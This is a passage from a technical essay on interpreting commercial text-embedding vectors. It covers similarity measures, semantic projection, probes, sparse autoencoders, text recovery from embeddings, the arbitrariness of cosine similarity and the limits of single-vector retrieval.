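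They also attribute at least part of the collapse on larger collections to scale. If a collection grows from 1,000 captions to 100,000, a caption's ten nearest neighbours go from being the closest 1% of the collection to the closest 0.01%, so the comparison requires much finer agreement. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

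This helps reconcile the two camps. The ten nearest captions out of about 1,000 varied ones may share little more than a broad subject, such as trains or birds. Agreement about them counts as local under this measure but may be quite coarse for someone studying concepts. Whether a model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "cow" is a much finer question.

Philosophers have raised a different objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but finds the Platonic explanation unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation that models could converge on. This matters little for attribution, since two models could resemble each other without either representing reality faithfully. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more relevant. It cites Gröger and colleagues' results to argue that some of the alignment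 may be spurious correlation, and suggests that a stronger hypothesis would need to analyse how models use their representations in tasks.

Chance scores also affect the comparison of commercial endpoints. Gorbett and Jana calculated their test scores from 2,000 texts. On that many texts, two unrelated sets of random vectors with as many dimensions as those of text-embedding-3-small would have a CKA of about 0.43. The true chance level is probably lower, and the classification results suggest that much of the similarity is real. But Gorbett and Jana describe a shuffled control only for a second measure, SVCCA, so it is unclear how far above chance their CKA scores of 0.595 to 0.881 are.

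### What convergence could justify

A wider gap between the two groups makes the mismatch in the previous section's example of animals and vehicles more extreme. Suppose an encoder places six concepts on a line, and a chat model exchanges the second and third member of each group:

| Concept | Cat | Dog | Cow | Lorry | Van | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the encoder | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
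| Position in the chat model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Across the 15 pairs of concepts, the correlation between distances in the two models is 0.999, and CKA is also 0.999. Yet every concept has a different nearest neighbour in each model. In the encoder, the distances are 1 for cat and dog, 2 for dog and cow, and 3 for cat and cow. In the chat model they are 3, 2 and 1, so the correlation among the animals is −1. The nine long distances between animals and vehicles almost entirely determine the score, so it can approach 1 even if the models disagree completely within each group.

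The direction from dog to cow is also reversed, going from 1 up to 3 in the encoder and from 3 down to 1 in the chat model. A researcher who used the encoder to identify this direction with a property such as size would get the sign wrong for the chat model.

Two models can also agree on nearest neighbours but have low CKA. For example, the encoder could have three added fruits at 200, 201 and 203, while the chat model keeps each group's internal order but puts the fruits at 100 and the vehicles at 200. All nearest neighbours would agree, but CKA would be only 0.25. This resembles the pattern that Gröger and colleagues describe, in which models share neighbourhoods but not the larger layout. From the encoder, a researcher could correctly infer that the chat model places cats near dogs, but not that it places animals closer to vehicles than to fruit.

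Convergence could best support findings about coarse categories. If many unrelated encoders separate animals from vehicles, it is reasonable to expect that a chat model does too, at some layer and for some prompts. The groups stay intact in both versions of the example, and the classification results show that encoders from different companies preserve broad distinctions well enough for one to replace another. But such a finding would apply to almost any competent language model, so it would reveal nothing distinctive about Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

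Agreement between models is much less reliable for a text's nearest neighbours. The overlap is often well above chance, but an average does not show which neighbours two models share. If they shared six of ten, using one model to predict a particular neighbour in the other would still be wrong four times in ten. The translations of medical records failed in this way, on texts that a general-purpose encoder does not separate well.

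Convergence does not support claims about directions or layers either. Rotating a model's representations does not change CKA or neighbour overlap, so neither measure can match a direction in one model to a direction in another. Many of the convergence studies also select the best-matching pair of layers after looking at the scores. Their results may show that some layer resembles an encoder's output, but not that the particular layer a researcher is studying does, or that a feature found in the encoder exists at a given depth of the chat model.

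Outsiders cannot check even the coarse findings for a closed chat model. CKA, neighbour overlap and linear maps all require hidden states from both models for the same texts, but the provider returns only the encoder's embeddings. The 2024 attacks that measured the width of OpenAI's models used token scores, so they could not reach the middle layers. Studies of open models can show how often encoders and chat models agree, but they don't measure how closely a particular endpoint matches a particular closed model.

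## What can the vectors show about how concepts are related?

Outsiders cannot compare an endpoint's vectors with a closed chat model's hidden states, but they can study the vectors. The vectors are direct evidence about the encoder that produced them, and often provide some evidence about the texts too. How much researchers can learn depends on what they compute from the vectors and what they compare the results with.

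### Grouping texts by similarity

The simplest analysis groups texts whose vectors lie close together. OpenAI's developer guide gives an example with 1,000 Amazon food reviews. The code uses k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. The guide reports four clusters: one about dog food, one of negative reviews and two of positive reviews.

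There are four clusters because the code sets k-means to return four, so the number is not a finding. The contents of the clusters are more informative. One cluster is about a product and the other three are about opinions, so closeness among these vectors reflects both subject and attitude. Descriptions of concepts may cluster for a similar mix of reasons.

To test whether the geometry reflects a particular relation, a researcher needs a separate measure of that relation to compare it with. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) used posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about other subjects, such as personal finance and fitness. They averaged the vectors of each community's posts and made a table of the distances between each pair of averages. They made a second table of distances from a list of symptoms, in which two communities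 are close if they share most of their symptoms. They then calculated the rank correlation between the tables, which is 1 if both put the pairs of communities in the same order from closest to farthest.

The models are two open encoders, the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding, although the title refers to LLMs. The main analysis requires only output vectors, so anyone could repeat it with a commercial endpoint.

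| Communities compared | 0.6B encoder | 4B encoder |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| All 28, controlling for the divide between mental health and other subjects | 0.567 | 0.609 |
| Only the 17 mental-health communities | 0.541 | 0.628 |
| Only the 17, after further training of the encoder | 0.712 | 0.763 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. A table that records only whether two communities fall on the same side of the mental-health divide correlates with the symptom table at 0.71, so the smaller encoder matches the symptoms no better than a program that can only recognise mental-health forums. Zhu and colleagues treat the third row as their main result because it compares communities on one side of the divide, where the divide cannot affect the result. The match in that row is moderate but well above zero.

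They also tested whether emotional tone, writing style or topics could explain the match. Controlling for topics had the largest effect, lowering the correlations to 0.42 and 0.45. These calculations appear to cover all 28 communities, so the mental-health divide may account for part of the remaining correlation.

For the last row, the researchers trained the encoders to recognise which community a post came from. The distances between the 17 communities then matched the symptom table more closely, although the training labels contained no symptoms. These distances therefore depend on the encoder's training as well as on the posts.

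### Comparison with human judgements

Researchers can also compare embeddings with people's judgments of how similar two texts are. To find a measure of how similar people find two descriptions, *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) first checked three encoders against human votes. OpenAI's Ada encoder agreed with the votes 83.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% for SBERT, an open sentence encoder, and 64.8% for CLIP. The study also reports that larger differences in Ada's cosine similarities reliably went with stronger human preferences.

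That is good evidence that Ada's similarities can stand in for human judgements of those descriptions. But Ada and the other two differed by more than 17 points, so researchers should run this check on the encoder they intend to use. Good agreement on one set of texts may not carry over to another. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark built from people's comparative judgements, finds that similarities from widely used text and multimodal encoders differ from human judgements.

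### Projection onto a line between opposites

A single similarity score combines many properties. A horse resembles a cat in being domestic and a wolf in being fairly large, and the score does not separate the two. Semantic projection isolates one property by drawing a line between the vectors of two opposites, such as "small" and "large", and finding each concept's position along it:

position of x = x · (large − small) / ‖large − small‖

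To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented encoder vectors of only three numbers, not scaled to length 1. If "small" is (1, 0, 2) and "large" is (4, 4, 2), the line from "small" to "large" is their difference, (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. If "mouse" is (1, 1, 3), its position along that line is (3 + 4 + 0)/5 = 1.4. A second pair of opposites, "little" at (2, 0, 1) and "big" at (2, 4, 4), gives a different line, (0, 4, 3). The last column uses the average of the two lines.

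| Animal | Invented vector | Small to large | Little to big | Average line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 1, 3) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Cat | (2, 1, 4) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Wolf | (3, 4, 1) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Horse | (2, 4, 5) | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Elephant | (5, 5, 2) | 7.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The first line gives the order mouse, cat, horse, wolf, elephant, which wrongly ranks the wolf as larger than the horse. The second line corrects this but ranks the horse as larger than the elephant. On the average line, all five animals are in the right order.

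The projection also changes which animals are neighbours. In the full space, the horse is closer to the cat (a distance of 3.2) than to the wolf (4.1). On the average line, it is 3.0 from the cat and 1.0 from the wolf.

*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size and cities by cost. For each combination, 25 people rated the items. The researchers used three words for each end of a scale and averaged the nine lines connecting the two ends.

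The median correlation between the projections and the human ratings was 0.47. In the median experiment, the projection ordered 65% of pairs of items as the raters did, compared with about 50% for guessing. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. The raters generally agreed with one another, so unreliable ratings do not explain most of the failures.

When Grand and colleagues projected the items onto the words for only one end of the line, the median correlation fell to 0.06. "Small" and "large" occur in many of the same contexts, and subtracting one vector from the other presumably removes what the words share.

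The main experiments used GloVe, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other. These vectors did not come from an embedding endpoint, but projection works on endpoint vectors too, and OpenAI's guide contains a version of it. To classify a review, the guide's sample code subtracts the review's similarity to "negative" from its similarity to "positive". For vectors of length 1, this difference is x · (positive − negative), where x is the review's vector, and it equals the projection apart from a constant factor.

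If GloVe vectors already order animals roughly by size, the same result from an endpoint is weak evidence that its encoder is special. The order may reflect only which words tend to occur together.

### Learning the line from examples

A linear probe finds a direction without relying on opposites. It starts with items whose ratings are known and learns a weight for each number in the vector:

predicted rating = w · x + b

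The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the predictions as accurate as possible for the known items, then tests them on other items. A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover the property from the encoder's vectors.

*Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) compares the two approaches using GloVe and the ratings from Grand and colleagues. It reports that an existing method combining human ratings with a line between opposites performs badly without the line. One likely reason is that 50 ratings are very few for choosing 300 weights.

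The problem is worse with endpoint vectors. A vector from text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 numbers, so a probe can normally fit the ratings of 50 animals perfectly even if the ratings are random. Only its predictions for animals left out of the fitting count as evidence.

OpenAI's guide keeps its training and test data separate. It trains a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 800 food reviews and predicts the star ratings of 200 others with an average error of 0.39 stars. Because the model is a random forest, this is not a linear probe. The guide also gives no baseline. If 80% of the reviews had five stars and the rest had four, always guessing five would give an average error of only 0.2.

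Gorbett and Jana's news classifier, described in the previous section, is stronger evidence. It was right far more often than guessing would be with four topics of similar size, so Google's vectors clearly carry information about topic in an accessible form.

### Splitting vectors into features

Projection and probing require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without being told what they are. It is a small neural network that learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

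x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and all but a fixed number of the weights hᵢ are 0. Each direction is a feature, which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers and trained separate autoencoders for each field. The smallest autoencoders they focused on had 3,072 features and could use 16 of them for each abstract.

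GPT-4o named each feature after being shown the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and some that did not activate it. A second chat model, GPT-4o mini, then used the name to predict whether the feature was active in six other abstracts. The median correlation between its predictions and the truth was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning, depending on the autoencoder. Six abstracts are too few to judge a single feature, but the medians summarise many features.

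GPT-4o names the features, which come from the encoder's vectors. A name that seems unusually apt may therefore reflect how well GPT-4o describes five abstracts more than how the encoder divides up the subject.

To find relations between features, O'Neill and colleagues also linked those that were often active in the same abstracts and arranged them from the most common to the rarest. This produced families in which a broad "parent" feature accompanies several narrower "children". In astronomy, with the smallest autoencoder, the parent in a typical family occurred with its children about 11 times as often as the children occurred with one another. For machine learning, the ratio was only 2.4.

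Such a family shows how topics combine in this collection of papers, as represented by the encoder. It does not depend on the angles between the features. The family could change if astronomers began to write about two topics together, even with the same encoder.

The researchers also tested whether the features affect search. For 50 queries from each field, they removed one feature from the query's vector and strengthened another. A chat model then compared the old and new search results and tried to identify the changed features from five options. It succeeded more often than when another chat model had reworded the query to make the same change. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the old and new queries, accuracy was about 20% higher. The features therefore predictably affect search results, though the experiment changed only the encoder's output, not its internal computation.

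O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they studied two narrow fields and did not compare their features with an established list of concepts, such as the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus. Later work studies other encoders. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to explain the search results of SimLM, an open encoder, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to match the features of search encoders to human concepts.

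### Recovering the text

An endpoint vector also contains information about the exact words of the text. Early methods could recover only an unordered set of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a program that can often recover a short text in full.

The program first guesses a text from the vector and sends the guess to the encoder that produced it. A second model then compares the guess's vector with the original and writes a corrected text. The program repeats this up to 50 times and, in its strongest setting, tries several corrections in each round.

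Elaasar and Lopes (2026) extended the method to newer endpoints in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, using at most five rounds and one correction per round. They ignored capitalisation when checking for exact matches.

| Study | Encoder | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base (open) | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
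| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 14.4% |

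The two studies' results are not directly comparable. Morris and colleagues' figure for 32-token texts embedded with text-embedding-ada-002 falls from 60.9% to 14.8% with only one correction per round, so the search settings strongly affect the result.

Elaasar and Lopes also did not run the program on shuffled vectors, a test that would have shown how much it can guess from its knowledge of English. The program must have used information from the vectors to reproduce nearly half of 800 instructions word for word. But many of the health questions use set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so the vector may supply only the name of the disease while the program guesses the rest.

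Because text can be recovered from embedding vectors, distances between endpoint vectors may partly reflect wording. Text recovery reveals much less about how the encoder arranges meanings. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR-base vectors, the quality of the recovered text fell to 13% of its original score, while search quality fell by only about 2%. Much of the information about exact wording must therefore lie in small differences between vectors that have little effect on which texts are close together.

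### Controls that make a result credible

A researcher who tries enough concepts, properties and phrasings will eventually find a striking pattern by chance. Shuffling the labels shows how often this happens. Five animals can be ordered in 120 ways. One order is correct, and four others have just one pair of neighbours swapped, so a random order does at least that well in 5 of 120 cases, or 4.2%. The first line in the invented example has one such swap, so it is only weak evidence.

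For longer lists, researchers use a random sample of shuffles. Grand and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles for each of their 52 experiments. They also corrected for the number of tests, because 52 tests at a 5% threshold would produce two or three false successes on average. After the correction, 32 experiments passed on both correlation and order.

A few extreme items can also produce a high correlation, if the vectors place whales and mice correctly but leave the animals between them in no particular order. An earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), removed the ten most extreme items from each successful experiment. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, so most of it did not depend on those items.

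Researchers should test several phrasings, because a result may depend on the choice of words. In the same version, the lines from different pairs of opposites for one property were far from parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 between one line and the average of the other eight. With an endpoint, researchers should also vary the text around each concept ("elephant", "an elephant", "the animal called an elephant") and any task label the service accepts. They should choose the phrasings before they see the results, or they may keep only those that give the result they hoped for.

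A simple baseline shows whether the encoder adds anything. Suppose the names of large animals are more common in print, and the encoder places common words towards "large". The size order could then be a side effect of word frequency. Partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the influence of a third quantity z:

r(xy without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For example, suppose the projection correlates with human size ratings at 0.5, and word frequency correlates with the projection at 0.6 and with the ratings at 0.7. Controlling for word frequency reduces the correlation between the projection and the ratings to 0.14. Researchers can control for the words' GloVe positions in the same way. If no correlation remains, simple word statistics are enough to explain the result.

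If a result from one endpoint passes these tests, it supports a claim about that encoder, such as "text-embedding-3-large arranges these 50 animals roughly by size when given these phrases". To make a broader claim, the researcher has to repeat the test with other encoders, preferably from different companies and with different backbones. Grand and colleagues repeated their experiments with four other models, including BERT. If encoders with little in common give similar results, the most likely explanation is a regularity in the language they were trained on.

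*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares human ratings of words with the token embeddings of three sizes of Google's Gemma. When people rate 301 words on 28 scales, such as good to bad and fast to slow, three broad dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity) account for much of the variation. Projecting the same words onto the same scales in the embeddings revealed a similar structure, with evaluation as the strongest dimension in all three models. The vectors came from Gemma's own weights, so the structure can be attributed to Gemma's input table. Finding the same pattern in an endpoint's vectors would support the claim that the structure is common in language, but would not show that any particular chat model contains it.

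## What can the vectors not show, even about the encoder itself?

A well-tested result, such as "text-embedding-3-large arranges these 50 animals roughly by size", describes an encoder's output. It doesn't show how the encoder produced the arrangement, whether anything depends on it, or whether another reasonable notion of similarity would give the same one. Some of these gaps exist because the endpoint returns so little, but others would remain even if OpenAI published the encoder's weights.

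### Why customers cannot trace the computation

A customer can change only the text, because the endpoint gives no access to individual layers or token positions. Suppose a researcher embeds "Dallas" and "Dallas, Texas" and finds that the two vectors are almost the same. The encoder may already activate something for Texas when it processes "Dallas", it may give little weight to whatever follows a comma, or it may place all short texts about American cities close together. Replacing "Texas" with "Ohio" would help narrow down the explanations. But to confirm the first one, the researcher would have to suppress the suspected Texas representation inside the network and check that the output changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude.

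Editing the returned vector, as O'Neill and colleagues did, cannot settle the matter either, because the encoder has already finished its work by then.

### A probe can read properties that similarity barely reflects

A linear probe can detect a property that the system does not use. For an endpoint vector, the closest thing to "use" is the similarity score, since search programs rely on it and contrastive training adjusts it.

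Cosine similarity may hardly reflect a property that a probe can detect perfectly. Suppose the last number in each vector is +0.1 for affirmative texts and −0.1 for negated ones, and the other numbers depend only on the subject and bring the vector's length to 1. A probe that uses the sign of the last number is always right, yet the cosine similarity between a text and its negation is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

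*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in encoders that match text with images. Adding "not" to a concept moved the text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. Ranking images along this direction placed images without the concept above images with it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the shift was only 31% as long as the original vector, so if the vectors with and without "not" both have length 1, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95. The paper concludes that the encoder represents negation and that the failure comes from how the similarity score uses that information.

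Another objection to probes is that a probe may have learned the answers during training instead of extracting them from the vectors. Suppose a researcher embeds ten sentences about each of 50 animals and trains a probe on eight sentences per animal to distinguish dangerous animals from harmless ones. The probe then classifies the remaining sentences with 92% accuracy. Because the training data included every animal, the probe could be identifying the animal from the vector and applying the label it learned for that animal.

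A control task tests for this. The researcher tosses a coin for each animal, gives all its sentences the resulting label, and trains a new probe on these random labels. If the new probe scores 90%, the original 92% is weak evidence that the vectors encode danger. If it scores 55%, the original result probably reflects something in how the vectors are arranged. Testing the original probe on animals it wasn't trained on addresses the same objection, but neither check shows that the property affects which texts the encoder gives similar vectors.

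### Similar in what respect?

OpenAI's 2022 encoders did well at classification and on several large search collections but poorly on sentence similarity. The table compares the largest of them, cpt-text XL, with SimCSE, an earlier academic encoder. Each similarity result is an average over five test sets that compare the model's similarity scores with human ratings. The lower two rows give results after further training on labelled sentence pairs, where a sentence that follows from another counts as a match and one that contradicts it counts as a mismatch.

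| Test | cpt-text XL | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Sentence similarity | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| Classification, after further training | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Sentence similarity, after further training | 80.3 | 83.6 |

Neelakantan and colleagues respond that sentence similarity is not a completely well-defined task. They ask whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar. Both describe someone loving something, but they share no people or objects. They suggest that their encoders might not be optimised for the definition of similarity these benchmarks use.

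The lower rows give the team's explanation some support, though the team had a motive to question a test its model lost. Training cpt-text on a different definition of which sentences belong together raised its similarity score by 9.2 points. The score still fell short of SimCSE's, so the definition is probably not the whole explanation.

The same training raised the classification score by only 0.4 points. An encoder's distances can therefore change considerably with little effect on classifiers built on its vectors, and a researcher who checks the encoder by its classification scores would miss the change.

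Providers also choose between definitions of closeness when they decide which version of an encoder to keep. Neelakantan and colleagues gave more weight to search and classification than to sentence similarity when choosing which version of cpt-text to evaluate. Closeness between two concepts in such an encoder therefore reflects a standard that the developers chose for other purposes.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

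Even with a clear definition of similarity, the cosine between two vectors can depend on arbitrary details of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for a simple kind of recommender system, which learns one vector for each viewer and one for each film, and predicts how much a viewer will like a film from the dot product of their vectors.

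Suppose film A is (1, 1), film B is (1, −1) and a viewer is (6, 2). The system can multiply every film's first number by 3 if it divides every viewer's first number by 3, because the two changes cancel out.

| Change to the films' first number | Film A | Film B | Viewer | Predicted scores for A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0 |
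| Multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0.8 |
| Divided by 3 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | (18, 2) | 8 and 4 | −0.8 |

The films are unrelated in the first version, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. All three versions make the same predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

This freedom depends on the training objective. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives that penalise large numbers in different ways. If the penalty applies to the product of the two tables of vectors, any such rescaling is equally good. In one extreme case, every item has a cosine similarity of 0 with every other item. Penalising each table separately makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but prove their results only for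 linear models.

The first proposed remedy is to train the model on cosine similarity, as OpenAI did with cpt-text. Stretching an axis would then change the cosines that the loss depends on, so the rescaled encoder would no longer be equally good. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) goes further and claims that the freedom to rescale axes vanishes completely if training keeps the item vectors at length 1.

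Requiring vectors to have length 1 does not always determine the cosines between them, as the two films show. Scaled to length 1, they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first number of each by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both still have length 1, and the viewers' vectors can compensate as before, but the cosine between the films has risen from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this change, because its length would become 1.22.

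Bouhsine's conclusion therefore holds only if the items vary enough. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) states this condition precisely for models that match images with text. For vectors of d numbers, it requires at least d(d + 1)/2 suitably varied items, or 1,180,416 for the 1,536-number vectors of text-embedding-3-small. Companies train encoders on far more texts than that, so arbitrary rescaling is probably not a serious problem for an endpoint whose encoder was trained on cosine similarity.

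OpenAI has not published the loss it used for its current encoders. Their vectors have length 1, but that does not identify the loss, because a company can rescale vectors to that length after training. This rescaling does not undo any earlier stretching.

Cosines can also misrepresent the texts even when they are unique. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, an ideal contrastive learner recovers the factors behind its data up to a rotation or reflection, which would leave all the angles correct. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) considers paired examples that do not vary in every respect. The loss then favours an encoder that changes the relative weight of what stays the same within each pair over one that preserves the true angles. Neighbouring passages on a web page nearly always share a language and a broad subject, so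 an encoder trained on such pairs may well weight these features differently than a person would.

Probes may not reveal linear distortions of the vectors. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) points out that one form of contrastive loss determines the vectors only up to a linear transformation. A probe can compensate for such a transformation even if it changes which vectors are nearest neighbours.

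### Sets of neighbours that one vector cannot produce

The number of entries in a vector also limits which groups of texts can be a query's nearest neighbours. If cat, dog, lorry and van lie on a circle in that order, the two closest to a query elsewhere on the circle are always next to each other. No query can therefore have cat and lorry, or dog and van, as its two closest concepts. Rearranging the four concepts only changes which two of the six pairs are impossible. With three numbers per vector instead of two, all six pairs become possible.

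Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, generalise this. They require every set of k documents out of n to be the top result for some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score in the set and the highest outside it. Queries that return different sets must then be some distance apart, and only a limited number of them fit on a sphere. With vectors of length 1 and d entries, this gives

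(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, each vector needs at least 12 numbers for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The last figure is more than the 3,072 numbers that text-embedding-3-large returns. Without the gap, about 2k + 1 numbers would be enough for sets of k documents in a collection of any size, but only if computers could store them with unlimited precision.

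Weller and colleagues also built a test set, LIMIT, from 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles match. The matching profiles all come from the same group of 46, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. The table shows how many of the matching profiles each method found.

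| Method | Found in the top 100 of 50,000 | Found in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, which stores many vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever, one vector of 4,096 numbers | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding, one vector of 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, one vector of 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The task was easy for the keyword search because the queries and profiles use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, the keyword search's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding. The text did contain the information needed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chat model, matched all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them together with the 46 profiles.

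Vector length alone cannot explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues dropped the text and adjusted the vectors directly, 12 numbers per vector were enough to retrieve every pair among 46 documents. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause on LIMIT and 19 other search datasets. They kept each document's vector fixed and calculated the query vector that gave the best possible results. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors could find at least 95% of the right documents. The actual encoders rarely found more than half, even after training on similar queries. On LIMIT, a trained Qwen3 encoder answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones.

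Wikum and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in learning where to put the query. That fits their results, but the high ceiling does not mean that the document vectors capture what each person likes, because random vectors would do about as well on LIMIT. In 768 dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the sum of any two is a query much closer to those two than to the other 49,998.

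For some tasks, a single vector may have to be impractically long. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct a family of search tasks for which a single vector's length must grow exponentially, while methods that store several vectors per text need only moderate space.

The LIMIT results mean that a low similarity between two texts' vectors is weak evidence that the texts are unrelated. A profile that states that Jon likes Hawaiian pizza can be far from the question "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", perhaps because the profile's single vector also has to represent dozens of other things that Jon likes.

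### Negation, word order and length

Search rarely requires an encoder to separate a statement from its denial, since both may be relevant to the same query. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measured the effect of negation in two encoders that match text with sound, CLAP and WAVE-7B. In both, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. In WAVE-7B, negating a concept had only 12% of the effect of replacing it with another concept.

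The paper also varied which sound in a description was negated, as in "rain but no thunder" and "thunder but no rain". These two phrases contain the same words, so the test bears on word order as well as negation. In WAVE-7B, such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The encoder's vectors mostly reflected which sounds the text mentioned, and much less which one was absent.

Commercial text encoders may handle negation better or worse than these audio models, and their usual benchmark scores do little to show which. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that it is still unclear how well general-purpose encoders capture negation, because benchmarks such as MTEB mostly test retrieval, classification and clustering.

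Customers can test an endpoint by comparing a sentence with its negation, a paraphrase and a sentence about something else, but they need to choose the sentences carefully. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) gives the prompt it used to generate pairs that were supposed to differ only in a negation word. In the prompt's example, an artist's "captivating" performances also become "underwhelming". An encoder could give those two sentences different vectors because of the changed adjective, even if the "not" had no effect.

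Similarity scores may also hide what an encoder represents about word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same token embeddings, so averaging those embeddings would give identical vectors. A transformer encoder can tell the sentences apart because its hidden states depend on each word's position. But contrastive training rewards this distinction only when a non-matching text differs from the matching one mainly in word order, which is probably rare among random web passages. If an endpoint gives the two sentences a cosine similarity of 0.97, the encoder may have lost the difference, or it may represent it in a direction that contributes little to the score.

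Text length also affects the vector. In an encoder that averages its last layer's states, a ten-token sentence supplies half of the states for a 20-token text but only 2% for a 500-token one. The sentence may affect the average by more than that share, because attention can spread its influence to other positions. Still, a researcher who describes one concept in a sentence and another in a long paragraph may mistake a difference in length or level of detail for a difference between the concepts.

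### Why single words make poor inputs

A word by itself often leaves open which concept is meant, so embedding one word for each concept can mislead. Suppose an encoder represents the financial sense of "bank" as (0, 1), the riverside sense as (1, 0), and the bare word as a mixture of the two, (0.2, 0.8). The bare word's cosine similarity is then 0.97 with the financial sense and 0.24 with the riverside sense. The low second figure would reflect how the encoder mixes the two senses, perhaps according to how often each occurs in its training texts, and would not show that riverbanks have little to do with rivers.

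Word frequency can also affect cosine similarity directly. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines between BERT's representations of words in context with human judgements. The cosines understated how similar frequent words were to other words and to other occurrences of the same word. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for multiple meanings. BERT is not a commercial encoder and the words appeared in sentences, but the finding is a good reason to check whether frequency alone explains a difference between common and rare concepts.

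Single words are also unlike most of the passages and queries that encoders learn from. Contrastive training therefore does little to directly constrain where an encoder places an isolated noun, and the noun's position may depend heavily on the starting weights or on the few short texts in the training data.

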